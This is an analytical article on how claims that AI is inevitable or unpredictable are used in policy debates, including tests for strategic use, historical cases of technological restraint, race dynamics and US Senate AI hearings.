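# Strategic use of inevitability and unpredictability claims in AI policy debates

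## What the two claims say and when their use is strategic

Arguments over how governments should treat artificial intelligence often include two kinds of claim. An inevitability claim is a statement that a technology or outcome will arrive whatever people choose to do. An unpredictability claim is a statement that nobody can know in advance how a system will behave, what it will be able to do or what harm it will cause. Company executives, legislators, AI safety campaigners, critics of the industry and lawyers in court make both kinds of claim, often for opposing purposes.

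Claims that AI is inevitable or unpredictable matter because they challenge assumptions behind rules and blame. Legislators who restrict a technology assume that people can still alter its course. A court deciding whether a company was careless usually asks whether the harm was foreseeable. Persuading people that AI is coming regardless therefore weakens the case for restricting it, and persuading a court that no one could have foreseen a harm weakens the case for blame. Either claim may be true in a given case, but both are also convenient for people who want to avoid restrictions or blame.

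### Inevitable or avoidable, predictable or not

To call a development inevitable is to claim that it will happen whatever people choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* defines fatalism as the thesis that events will occur "no matter what we do", and determinism as the thesis that earlier states of the world, together with the laws of nature, fix everything that follows. Human decisions can be among the causes in a deterministic world, but they make no difference in a fatalist one. An inevitability claim has the fatalist form, and it often rests on technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic while society adapts. Someone who says that AI will advance because firms and governments will go on choosing to build it is making a weaker claim, since it is a forecast about choices and would be false if they chose differently.

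Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, has stated the fatalist form more openly than most. In an essay for The Technium, he granted that every technology is inevitable in the trivial sense that people would invent it again if history started over. In his more substantial sense, an inevitable technology proceeds "beyond the free choices of several billion humans".

Many people who sound like Kelly mean only that something is very likely. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini distinguish "strong" believers in an AI transformation, who think it must happen, from "weak" ones, who think it probably will. They put the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the weak. Bostrom said a radical change in the human condition depends on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence beyond any person's, being feasible. He thought both were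 likely but neither was guaranteed. The difference between "90 percent likely" and "inevitable" matters because policymakers might try to enlarge the remaining 10 percent.

Unpredictability claims need similar care, because something can be unpredictable in one respect and easy to predict in another. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which actions an intelligent system will take, even when they know its final goals. This definition still allows statistical prediction. Yampolskiy points out that the engineers who built Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not tell which move it would make next, but they knew it would try to win, and it won.

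Neither claim implies the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that, for human beings and other finite predictors, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all". A chaotic system, for example, can obey fixed laws and still be impossible for such predictors to forecast. Predictability and inevitability are also independent, as four everyday cases show.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
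|---|---|---|
| **Inevitable** | The next high tide. Nobody can stop it, and a printed table gives the time. | The next earthquake on an active fault. It will come, and nobody can name the day. |
| **Avoidable** | Milk boiling over on a high flame. Anyone can see it coming and turn down the gas. | The winner of a club raffle. The club need not hold one, and if it does, nobody knows whose ticket will come up. |

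People often talk about AI as they do about earthquakes, as something sure to come but hard to predict in detail. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote in 1983 that a technological "singularity" was coming, after which human affairs would be unrecognizable. According to Fisher and Severini, Vinge was more certain of its arrival than of the technical process behind it, which he said "cannot yet be predicted" and was in any case "not important".

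Kelly holds a milder version. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future*, an interview about his book *The Inevitable*, he compared technology to rain falling in a valley. No one can predict the path of a single drop, but the water goes down. He said telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. So a direction can be fixed while the details stay unknown. Kelly adds that people have "a lot of choice" about the details, but his comparison doesn't support this, because a raindrop's path is hard to predict even though nobody chooses it. Being unable to predict the details doesn't mean we can choose them, and only the claim about choice leaves a legislature anything to decide.

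### How a claim sets the terms of a debate

Either claim can settle what a debate is about before anyone looks at the evidence. Communication scholars call this framing. In *Framing*, Robert Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", or easier to notice and remember, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, cause, moral judgement or remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American news, in which the problem was a foreign civil war, the cause was communist rebels, the moral judgement was that the rebels were guilty of atheistic aggression, and the remedy was American support for the other side.

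An inevitability claim can supply all four parts. The problem becomes how to adapt to AI rather than whether to build it. The cause is progress or foreign competition more than any company's decision. Objecting looks futile or naive, and the remedy is to prepare. An unpredictability claim makes a harm look like an accident caused by the machine, for which nobody deserves much blame. The remedy is less settled, because listeners may conclude that nobody knows enough yet to write rules, or to release the product.

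Entman illustrates how wording affects choices with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Given this description, 72 percent preferred the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that option, 22 percent chose it.

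Omission can matter as much as wording. Entman observes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news presented two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later, and hardly mentioned negotiation. A debate confined to when advanced AI should arrive and which country should build it first similarly leaves out the option of not building it. Still, Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on its audience, since people bring their own convictions. He also says that communicators frame both consciously and unconsciously, so finding a frame does not show that someone intended it.

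Researchers find frames through discourse analysis, the systematic study of how texts and speech present an issue and whom that serves. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a study of two essays on artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of task), examines the phrase "it worked", which leaves out the people taking decisions and risks. "We made it work" or "we bet that it would work" would have included them. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, took six US Senate hearings, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony, selected passages of mostly about three lines, and grouped them by the understanding of AI they expressed. Computers make it possible to analyze more text. One project traced keywords and sentiment through 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, though *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026)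 notes that there is still relatively little research on AI discourse at that scale.

Much of this work belongs to a school called critical discourse analysis. According to van Dijk (2015), in *Critical Discourse Analysis*, the school has no single method, but its members share the purpose of exposing and challenging the abuse of social power, and they "take an explicit position". They are honest about this position, but it is still a reason to read their results with some care. An analyst who looks for corporate power in a transcript will probably find it, and might not put the same phrase in the same category if it came from a critic of the industry. Studying wording also cannot establish whether AI is in fact inevitable or what a speaker privately believed.

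### Strategic use, lying and honest belief

Strategic use means choosing a claim, or how strongly to state it, for its effect on an audience, whether or not the speaker believes it. Suppose an executive thinks AI development will probably continue under any likely law. She tells a committee that it is "inevitable" because "probably" would invite questions about what might stop it. Her choice of word is strategic even if she has half persuaded herself that "inevitable" is accurate.

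Lying is narrower. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false, and intends the other person to believe it. A speaker who is sincerely wrong is therefore not lying, and neither is one who misleads by saying something true, which philosophers call paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with him last night. Policy debate probably contains far more paltering than lying. "No one can predict exactly what this system will say" may be true, but a speaker may also use it to avoid mentioning that the company measured how often the system gives dangerous advice.

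Honest error differs from strategic use because the speaker says what she believes, for the reasons that led her to believe it, and is wrong. It is harder for outsiders to distinguish strategic use from a sincere belief that benefits the speaker. People who think AI will transform everything are more likely than others to start AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund them. Beliefs will therefore match interests across the industry even if nobody chooses words for effect. The difference is whether the speaker would have made the same claim, as strongly, if it had harmed her interests.

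Strategic use is not always wrong. A safety campaigner who picks the most alarming of five true statements is using it strategically. A doctor does the same when telling a frightened patient that 95 percent of people survive an operation, without mentioning the 5 percent who die. Van Dijk uses the word "manipulation" only for control over what people think that serves the speaker's interests and harms theirs, so the speaker's sincerity does not determine whether a claim is manipulative.

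A claim can be true even if the person making it profits when others believe it. Logicians call inferring that a claim is false from the speaker's interest in it a circumstantial ad hominem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a factory owner whose studies find pollution within the legal limit. The owner gains from that result, but the studies may still be sound. In AI policy, people on every side accuse their opponents of self-interest. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who dismissed people who warn about AI as "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", by which he meant executives who would profit if regulation shut out their competitors. Andreessen invests in AI and has interests of his own. If a speaker's profit refuted a claim, it would refute both "this rule is needed" and "this rule is not needed", since somebody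 makes money either way, but the two claims cannot both be false.

A speaker's interests do affect how far to trust their word. Readers can check an argument that a company publishes with its data, regardless of who made it, but when the company asks them to trust internal results they can't see, its stake in the matter is a good reason to want a second opinion.

### Four tests

Four questions help to tell how a speaker is using a claim and whether the claim supports the policy.

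1. The audience test: does the speaker say the same thing to investors, courts and legislators?
2. The change test: does the claim change when the speaker's interests change, or when the evidence does?
3. The symmetry test: does the speaker apply the same standard to benefits and to harms?
4. The inference test: if everyone grants the claim, does the policy conclusion follow?

The audience test works only when the statements being compared make claims about the same thing. Securities lawyers push companies to list every risk in a prospectus, while a sales brochure is written to sell, so a difference in emphasis between the two proves little. The test requires a speaker to tell one audience that a specific proposition about a system is nearly certain and tell another that nobody can know whether the same proposition is true. Even then, the contradiction is evidence about the speaker, and one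 of the two statements may well be true.

The change test requires knowing when a speaker's position, evidence and interests changed. People should revise their views when new evidence comes in, and a speaker who does so against her own interests has given decent evidence of sincerity. A reversal that follows a merger or a lawsuit, without new evidence, suggests insincerity. In AI, evidence and interests often change together, because the firms that build the largest systems gain better information and a larger stake in the same months.

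*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, describes it as dangerous to presume that developers can accurately predict good outcomes while their lawyers argue that harm is impossible to predict. The symmetry test catches this pattern. Listeners can create the same imbalance, as the senators in Leach's hearings did when they repeated the promised benefits and left out the witnesses' caveats. Some asymmetry is legitimate. A drug company tests a pill on the disease it is supposed to treat, so it knows more about the pill's effect on that disease than about a side effect in one patient in 50,000. The symmetry test applies equally to a critic who treats every forecast of harm as established and every forecast of benefit as hype.

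The inference test concerns only whether the conclusion follows from the claim, whatever the speaker's motive. Winter is inevitable, but houses still need insulation. Kelly himself says that the internet was bound to come but that people had to decide whether it would be open or closed. Arguments often fail this test through equivocation, where a word changes its meaning partway through. "Inevitable" first means that somebody will build something of this kind, and later that this company must be free to release this product next spring. "Unpredictable" can shift in the same way, first describing the exact wording of a chatbot's answer and later whether the chatbot will ever say anything defamatory.

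### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, Ruth Hallam runs a company that sells an AI reading tutor to schools. She says that every classroom will have such a tutor within ten years, whatever school boards decide. She says this to investors, to a state education committee, and under oath when a school district sues over a contract. She already believed it as a teacher, before she had anything to sell. After a disappointing trial of the tutor, she moved her date from five years to ten and lost an investor as a result. Hallam does well on the audience test and the change test, and there is little sign that she chose the forecast for its effect.

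The committee then asks how the tutor might help or harm children. Hallam answers that it will raise reading scores by a fifth, a figure from one pilot in four schools. Asked about pupils who received false or frightening replies, she says that nobody can know how a conversational program will behave with a particular child. But the pilot also logged those replies, and four schools are either enough to estimate both the average gain and a rough rate of bad replies, or too few to estimate either. So Hallam fails the symmetry test. She also fails the inference test, because she argues that the state should stop requiring independent testing before schools buy the tutors since they are coming anyway, when testing matters more if every child is going to use one.

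It is hard to say whether Hallam's talk of unpredictability is strategic. It certainly helps sales, but people who love their own product are often this one-sided about it, and she gives investors the same account, which looks more like a blind spot than a tactic. The committee doesn't have to settle this question to do its work. It can ask why all boards will buy the product if they are free to refuse it, request the pilot's logs, and keep the testing rule.

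## Arguments that advanced AI is inevitable

People who call advanced AI inevitable may mean any of five things, and each leaves policymakers something different to decide.

- It is physically bound to happen, like the next solar eclipse, and nothing anyone does will matter.
- It is bound to happen if research continues. People could still stop the research, though the price might be high.
- It is bound to happen under present incentives. Developers will build it as long as it brings them money, prestige or security, and a law, tax or treaty could change what it brings.
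- Someone has already released it and nobody can recall it. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers a user needs to run it, copies can spread to any number of computers. This applies only to models that already exist.
- It is very likely. This is a forecast, and it may be wrong.

Most serious arguments that advanced AI is inevitable are about continued research or present incentives. It doesn't follow from either that regulation is pointless.

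### Strong technological determinism

The boldest argument, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil has developed most fully, is that technology grows according to its own law. As Fisher and Severini describe his view, he starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil grants that any single technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, rapid growth and then a plateau. But he argues that new technologies build on old ones, each curve is steeper than the last, and the whole series grows exponentially. He traces this pattern from the Big Bang to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse, an outcome he calls our "destiny".

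Exponential growth proves that advanced AI must come only if the growth is real, will continue, will lead to machines more intelligent than people, and can't be interrupted by any human decision. The record of such extrapolations is poor. More than a century ago, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the rate at which coal extraction doubled and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Progress in 2025 was fast, but it did not reach that rate. Sceptics who fit curves have done no better. Theodore Modis, who thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential, predicted in 2005 that internet use would level off at around 72 percent. In the United States it is now about 92 percent. Past data can't easily settle the dispute, because the two curves look alike early on. On a standard S-curve, a quantity at 1 percent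 of its ceiling still grows at 99 percent of the exponential rate.

The weakest premise is that human decisions cannot interrupt the trend, since the trend consists of human decisions. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity has been halving about every 13 years. Until recently, progress stayed steady only because firms and governments kept choosing to spend more on research, though AI may reverse the decline in productivity by doing some of the work. The second law of thermodynamics does not make human-level AI inevitable either, since it also holds on planets with no computers. In Obsolete's *Human-level AI is not inevitable*, the journalist Garrison Lovely describes effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement whose followers derive that inevitability from the second law.

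Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, defends a more modest determinism in its founders' post "The future of AI is already written". Drago's *Technocalvinism* sums up the post's message as "you can't beat them, so you might as well join them". Another reply, *Human agency at stake*, reduces the case to two theses: people discover the tree of possible technologies rather than forging it, and people do not control their technological path. Even if the first is true, the second could be false, because people could still choose which of the possible technologies to develop and whether to develop any.

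### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009) made a more careful argument in *The Future of Humanity*, called the technological completion conjecture. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts do not "effectively cease", people will eventually gain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He reasons that people will reach a neglected capability by some indirect route, or that general advances will make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Karpf, in *The myth of technological inevitability*, quotes a cruder version from 1998 by Andy Grove of Intel, which leaves out Bostrom's condition: "Whatever can be done, will be done."

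Applying the conjecture to advanced AI assumes that such AI is possible. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn have doubted that anything non-biological could be truly intelligent. Their doubt hardly matters for policy, because a machine that can do a scientist's or a soldier's work will change the world whether or not it understands what it is doing.

The conjecture itself is harder to defend, and Bostrom names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to achieve, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology that they could develop, even as research continues in other fields. A permanent, successful ban on one kind of AI would be an example of the second. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail is therefore circular, because the conjecture already assumes that no such ban will last.

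Bostrom's claim also has no date. "Eventually" could mean 2030 or 2300, and a government would benefit greatly from twenty more years to prepare, even if Bostrom is right. He adds that having a capability does not mean using it, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive. For example, if someone had invented seat belts before the car, drivers would not have waited decades for them. Planning the order is difficult because it requires finding two workable paths that others aren't already pursuing and predicting where each one leads.

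### When competition narrows choice

The seat belt example comes from Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind and wrote his doctoral thesis on technological determinism. He suggests that competition could keep developers going even if many of them would rather stop. In a 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he replied to an old saying against determinism, that technology only opens a door, by saying that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

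On his account, people have real choices about what to build locally and in the short run. But every way of life needs resources and has to survive its neighbours. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the others must eventually adopt it too or fall behind, even if nobody wants that outcome.

His main example is Japan, which chose to largely give up guns and kept to that choice until a better-armed country arrived. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years, the government gathered the people who knew how to make firearms in one place and paid them not to, until the country had largely lost the skill. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would be back in a year. Within about 15 years Japan had a new regime set on learning everything it could from Western industry.

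Dafoe works for a company that builds advanced AI, and the theory suits the company's interests. But he developed it as an academic in the early 2010s, years before he joined, so he does well on the change test.

The Japanese case also shows that competition takes away the choice to refuse a technology only when the technology gives its users an advantage, a rival adopts it, and that rival can reach a society that refuses it. The sea protected Japan for two centuries. With AI, distance gives little protection, but the advantage is less certain, since a state that deploys a system it cannot control may weaken itself. The pressure Dafoe describes begins when one group goes ahead. Until then, rivals who all fear the result have a reason to agree not to start, if they can check on each other.

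Whether technological change looks inevitable also depends on the timescale. Dafoe observes that scholars who study individual decisions tend to find choice in the history of technology, while scholars who study long periods tend to find fixed patterns. He compares them to scientists studying water, some of whom look at wind and thrown rocks while another notices that the sea rises with the Moon. All of them have found something real, but legislators writing rules for the next five years are working on the short timescale, where scholars tend to find choice.

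### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

Individual developers often cite competition to justify their own work. According to Obsolete, people in AI labs reason that if they don't build human-level AI, someone else will, and "less responsibly, of course". Executives and senators also use this argument. It works only if another developer is able and willing to build such AI, would finish at about the same time, would make a version that is no safer, and would act the same way if the first developer quit.

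A firm that quits developing a powerful AI system can prevent harm even if a competitor later builds a similar one, depending on when that system and good safeguards arrive. In a hypothetical case, Firm A would finish its system in month 24 and Firm B would finish a similar one in month 30. Once either system is in use, there are ten serious accidents a month until regulators have good safeguards in month 36. If A continues, there are 12 dangerous months and 120 accidents. If A quits, there are six dangerous months and 60 accidents, so its exit prevents 60 accidents even though A was right that someone else would build the system.

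A might reply that B is careless. If B's system caused 15 accidents a month, the total after A's exit would be 90, so quitting would still prevent 30. The break-even point is 20 a month, so to show that staying is safer, A needs evidence that B would be more than twice as dangerous. Calling B "less responsible" is too vague to show that. A's exit could also change when B finishes. If A's engineers went to work for B and B finished in month 27, quitting would prevent only 30 accidents. If B had been relying on A's published research and slipped to month 33, quitting would prevent 90. Delay also postpones the system's benefits, which A can fairly count in favour of staying.

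Suppose five firms are due to finish advanced AI systems in months 24, 25, 26, 27 and 28, and the accidents depend only on whether anyone has released one. The leader quitting alone would prevent ten accidents, while any other firm quitting alone would prevent none. If all five quit and nobody replaces them before month 36, there are no accidents. Each firm can truthfully say that its own exit would change little or nothing, but this supports a rule that binds all five much better than it supports having no rule.

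The argument is weaker still as an excuse. What a firm is responsible for if it stays doesn't depend on how much difference it would make by quitting. If A releases a system that causes 120 accidents, A caused all 120, including the 60 that B's system would have caused if A had quit, just as a burglar is guilty even if someone else would have robbed the same house. The replacement argument can establish that quitting alone would be a large sacrifice for A and achieve little, which bears on whether A ought to quit. It doesn't excuse A from building carefully or from answering for the damage.

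### Published methods and cheap computing

A rule that binds every AI developer works only if officials can find them all. Some people think this is hopeless because AI methods are public and computing keeps getting cheaper. They expect that someone will eventually build advanced AI without officials noticing.

Dafoe gives the history behind this view. The idea of training neural networks by gradient descent, which means adjusting a network step by step to reduce its errors, came long before computers were cheap enough to make much use of it. Once they were, any doctoral student could experiment, and if one person had missed a discovery, another would probably have made it. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas suggests instead, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), that neural networks may have arrived decades late because early money and attention went to symbolic AI, which works with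 explicit rules. Both accounts may be partly right, but if Maas is right, funding decisions can shift the timing of a discovery by decades.

Falling computing prices mostly undermine controls on a fixed level of ability. Suppose training a model of a certain ability costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every year. After ten years it costs about $1 million, and a rule that relied on the expense no longer works. Controls on computing therefore could not keep today's abilities rare forever, but they could probably slow progress on the most advanced systems for years. The same fall in prices lets the richest developers build far stronger systems for $1 billion, so the most advanced systems at any given time may still come from a few large sites that inspectors can find. Leading companies also keep many of their recent methods secret.

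Released models are the hardest to control, and pessimists about regulation are mostly right about them. But *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that it is much easier to regulate against an innovation than against its spread. If nobody can recall a model after its release, any decision to restrict it has to come before then.

### Technologies that people held back

The simplest way to test the claim that "whatever can be done, will be done" is to look for things people could have done but chose not to do. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, though he says many need much more analysis. In Verfassungsblog he mentions radiological "death dust" weapons, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up, and Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, which never got past the planning stage.

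Some of his cases are doubtful, and a few examined closely would be more useful than a long list. He attributes the decline of early electric cars to the more masculine image of petrol cars and to drivers' wish to go touring, but the batteries were also poor. Dafoe thinks such claims often overstate the importance of early choices, because some technologies were more practical than others.

Human reproductive cloning is the best-known example of a technology that was called inevitable but did not arrive. After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton put a moratorium on federal funding for human cloning research, and other governments took similar steps. In *WIRED* magazine's coverage from 1997 to 2002, Karpf found writers and interviewees who were sure these measures would not prevent human cloning. "Cloning is inevitable," wrote the physicist Richard Seed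 in 1998. "If I don't do it, someone else will." The president of a biotechnology company told the magazine it was "too bloody easy", and a cover story in February 2001 predicted a human clone within 12 months, but none appeared. Lovely, in The Guardian, attributes this to restraint, because human cloning has been technically possible for over a decade. Karpf puts more weight on how hard it would have been without public money and respectable laboratories, given that Dolly took 277 attempts. In both accounts, governments helped to prevent something that people had called unstoppable. However, cloning was easy to give up because hardly anyone needed a clone.

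In the 1970s, biologists who feared new risks slowed research on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. They first banned certain experiments themselves and then accepted regulation. The research resumed under rules and became the basis of an industry. This case shows that scientists can pause a promising field while they work out how to make it safer, but it is not evidence that they could have given the field up.

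Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since states wanted them badly. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but nine states still have the bomb. Restraint limited how many countries own nuclear weapons but did not prevent the weapons from existing. Similar restraint with AI would offer little reassurance if a single developer's mistake could do worldwide harm.

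| | Cost | Military value | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Modest equipment, many failed attempts | Almost none | A secret attempt is hard to spot, but a DNA test can check a claimed success |
| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Low, with much of the money from public grants | Some, for biological weapons | Experiments are hard to see, but funders could set conditions |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, with scarce materials and large plants | Very high | Inspectors can monitor plants and materials, but may miss secret design work |
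| The most advanced AI | Very high to train, low to copy | High, and spread across many uses | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |

AI is most like nuclear weapons before training and least like them afterwards, when a thief could steal the whole system as a file. Maas also lists features that have helped developers to hold back in the past: a long development period with an uncertain payoff and nothing to sell in the meantime, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He judges all of these weaker or absent in AI. One of his cases is about AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Others continued working on AI, as one would expect from the replacement argument, though it took them decades.

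### Expectation and hindsight

Belief that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. The usual example is a bank run, which Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, takes from the sociologist Robert Merton. Customers hear that a sound bank is failing, rush to withdraw their money, and so make it fail. Fisher and Severini describe a similar process in AI. People who think human-level AI is certain to come want to be first, so they invest heavily in it, and their rivals take this as a reason to do the same. Fisher and Severini write that if such AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because "enough powerful competitors" came to believe that it was.

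Predicting a race for advanced AI can help cause one. Suppose two governments are deciding whether to race. Each scores the result at 10 if neither races, 4 if both do, 8 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. If a government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will race, then racing is worth 4*p* + 8(1 − *p*) on average and holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*). Racing is the better choice whenever *p* is above one third. Two governments that trust each other will therefore hold back, which confirms their trust. If advisers persuade each that the other is 50 percent likely to race, both will race, and the advisers' warning will look correct even if the governments would otherwise have held back.

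But if the score for racing alone rises from 8 to 12, racing is better whatever the rival does. Beliefs about the rival then make no difference, so more trust wouldn't stop the race. Much of the disagreement over whether a race is unavoidable is about which of these situations the world is in, and so about how much a lone winner would gain.

However confident people are, they cannot build a machine that physics forbids. A prediction can also help prevent what it predicts. Jedlička argues that forecasts of an AI takeover may provoke enough fear and organized opposition to change the course of events, a possibility that forecasters who simply extend current trends tend to miss.

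Hindsight makes inevitability look more common than it is. People can trace the steps that led to a technology and easily conclude that no other steps were possible. Technologies that nobody built leave few traces, and Maas warns that when people do remember one, they often assume it could never have worked. If someone calls every technology that arrived inevitable and every one that didn't unworkable, no historical evidence could contradict them. Critics can make the opposite mistake by counting every abandoned project as a triumph of human choice, including those that engineers dropped because they were useless. Forecasts written beforehand are a better guide. In 1998, *WIRED* published a description of human cloning that was as certain as anything now said about AI.

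### Why the argument from incentives is still strong

The critics have good answers to determinism, but they sometimes write as though people could easily choose otherwise just because AI depends on their choices. A free choice can still be very predictable, as when most people offered double their salary for the same work take it.

Recent progress has strengthened this argument. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Fisher and Severini quote, doubted that AI could do better than people by learning from them. AI systems have since outperformed human experts at a growing number of tasks. Karpf's explanation of why cloning stalled also weakens his own case. He argues that private investors stay away from basic research until its uncertainty has turned into ordinary financial risk. That has already happened with AI. Each new model brings in customers, so developers can keep going without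 faith in a distant goal.

Rivalry between states matters even more. Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, class AI with general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and electricity. They argue that such technologies may have changed warfare more deeply than narrower inventions such as aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons. Governments lost almost nothing by giving up cloning, but one that gave up advanced AI while its rivals did not might fall behind both economically and militarily. Its rivals could then coerce it, as the United States did Japan when Commodore Perry's warships pressured it into opening its ports in 1854.

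These arguments support the claim that advanced AI will arrive if present incentives continue, but governments set many of those incentives. They fund research, buy the products, decide who pays for accidents, and control chip exports. The stronger the incentives are, the more a rule would have to change them. A law in one country might only move the work abroad. An agreement would have a better chance if it covered the few states and companies able to build the largest systems, let each of them check on the others, and left little to gain from being the first to cheat. Checking would be the hardest part, because a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one running a permitted model.

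## Inevitability claims in hearings, company texts and national strategies

A legislator who believes that nothing can stop AI may give up on rules that would change the incentives to build it. Several researchers have looked for this belief in Senate testimony, company writing and national plans, and found it almost everywhere, partly because they defined it loosely. Their studies are still useful because the texts they collected show people basing quite different policies on the same claim.

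### Six Senate hearings

Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. While coding the testimony, Leach wrote memos on the speakers' shared understandings of AI and settled on three: AI will bring tremendous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American companies that build it are serving the nation's values. The paper gives examples of each but doesn't include a count of the passages or witnesses that expressed it.

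It is also unclear how far industry dominated the hearings. Leach writes that ten of the 16 participants represented industry, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight are labeled only "tech industry", three more combine industry with academia or ethics research, and two used to work in industry. Industry's share is therefore 38, 52 or 62 percent, depending on which of these groups one counts. The broadest count includes people who disagree with the large companies, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

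Leach illustrates the inevitability theme with four speakers from the first three hearings. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, said that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", because the algorithms are public and anyone can easily send software around the world. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, never called AI inevitable, but Leach finds the assumption in his contrast between releasing AI gradually and building a very powerful system in secret, which leaves out the option of not building it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of the experts' call for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared AI to a gold rush with hardly any law enforcers.

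Leach argues that the industry used inevitability to claim that AI's spread could not and should not be limited, and that the same logic led Blumenthal to conclude that Congress would not slow AI or meaningfully shape it. The official transcripts support only part of this account.

Booker made the remark at the May 2023 hearing, published as the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*. He had just called it "obviously unacceptable" for Congress to do little or nothing, and pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars. He then used the genie to introduce a question about how to set up an AI agency. He asked the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles". Marcus was separating systems that companies have already released from systems that nobody has built, and the genie metaphor fits only the first group.

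Blumenthal rejected a pause but supported regulation. In his July opening statement, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he called AI "an inexorable flow of development" but also proposed a regulatory agency, licences for high-risk AI development, independent testing, and legal limits on the use of AI in elections and nuclear warfare. His doubts about a pause are still open to criticism. The image of a gold rush without law enforcers describes present incentives, but senators are among the few people who can provide enforcement. Blumenthal was partly predicting what his own colleagues would do, and such a prediction can come true because enough of them believe it.

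By September he was making an inevitability claim of his own. "There will be regulation," he said in the hearing published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), and the only question was "how soon and what". He hoped for legislation by the end of the year, but 2023 ended without it, an example of how supporters of regulation can be as overconfident about what is coming as its opponents.

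Dally fits Leach's account best, though even he accepted stricter licensing for AI services in high-risk sectors. He disputed that the United States could control the underlying technology, saying that no nation or company "controls a chokepoint to AI development". NVIDIA sells the chips that such controls would restrict. Seven weeks earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the same subcommittee that chips and the equipment for making them have many more bottlenecks than software. Amodei had the better case in this disagreement between industry witnesses, because published algorithms cannot be withdrawn, while chip factories are physical and cannot be sent electronically.

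### What companies and their leaders write

In *The Power of Inevitability*, Nieborg, Karppi and boyd (2025) examined 44 texts by or about OpenAI, including blog posts, congressional testimony, leaked emails, patents, podcasts and magazine articles. They conclude that OpenAI's leaders present artificial general intelligence as sure to come and dangerous in the wrong hands, so that OpenAI seems the natural choice to build and guard it. On their account, the company regularly asks governments for rules and tries to define the dangers those rules should address, rather than using inevitability to oppose all regulation.

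The clearest example is a 2023 blog post by three of OpenAI's leaders, who wrote that superintelligence was "inherently part of the technological path we are on", and that stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might fail anyway. The first claim is technological determinism. The second describes what stopping would require, which is more useful because people can check it. Inspecting a few dozen large data centres would require far less surveillance than watching every computer, though it would become less effective as computing costs fall.

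Nieborg and colleagues argue that a claim of inevitability would require knowing every possible course of action, which nobody can do. This argument is too broad, since it would also rule out calling the tides inevitable. Their conference paper is short and doesn't explain how they chose or coded the texts. Because the collection mixes OpenAI's own words with journalists' accounts of the company, a reader can't tell how much of the inevitability talk is OpenAI's.

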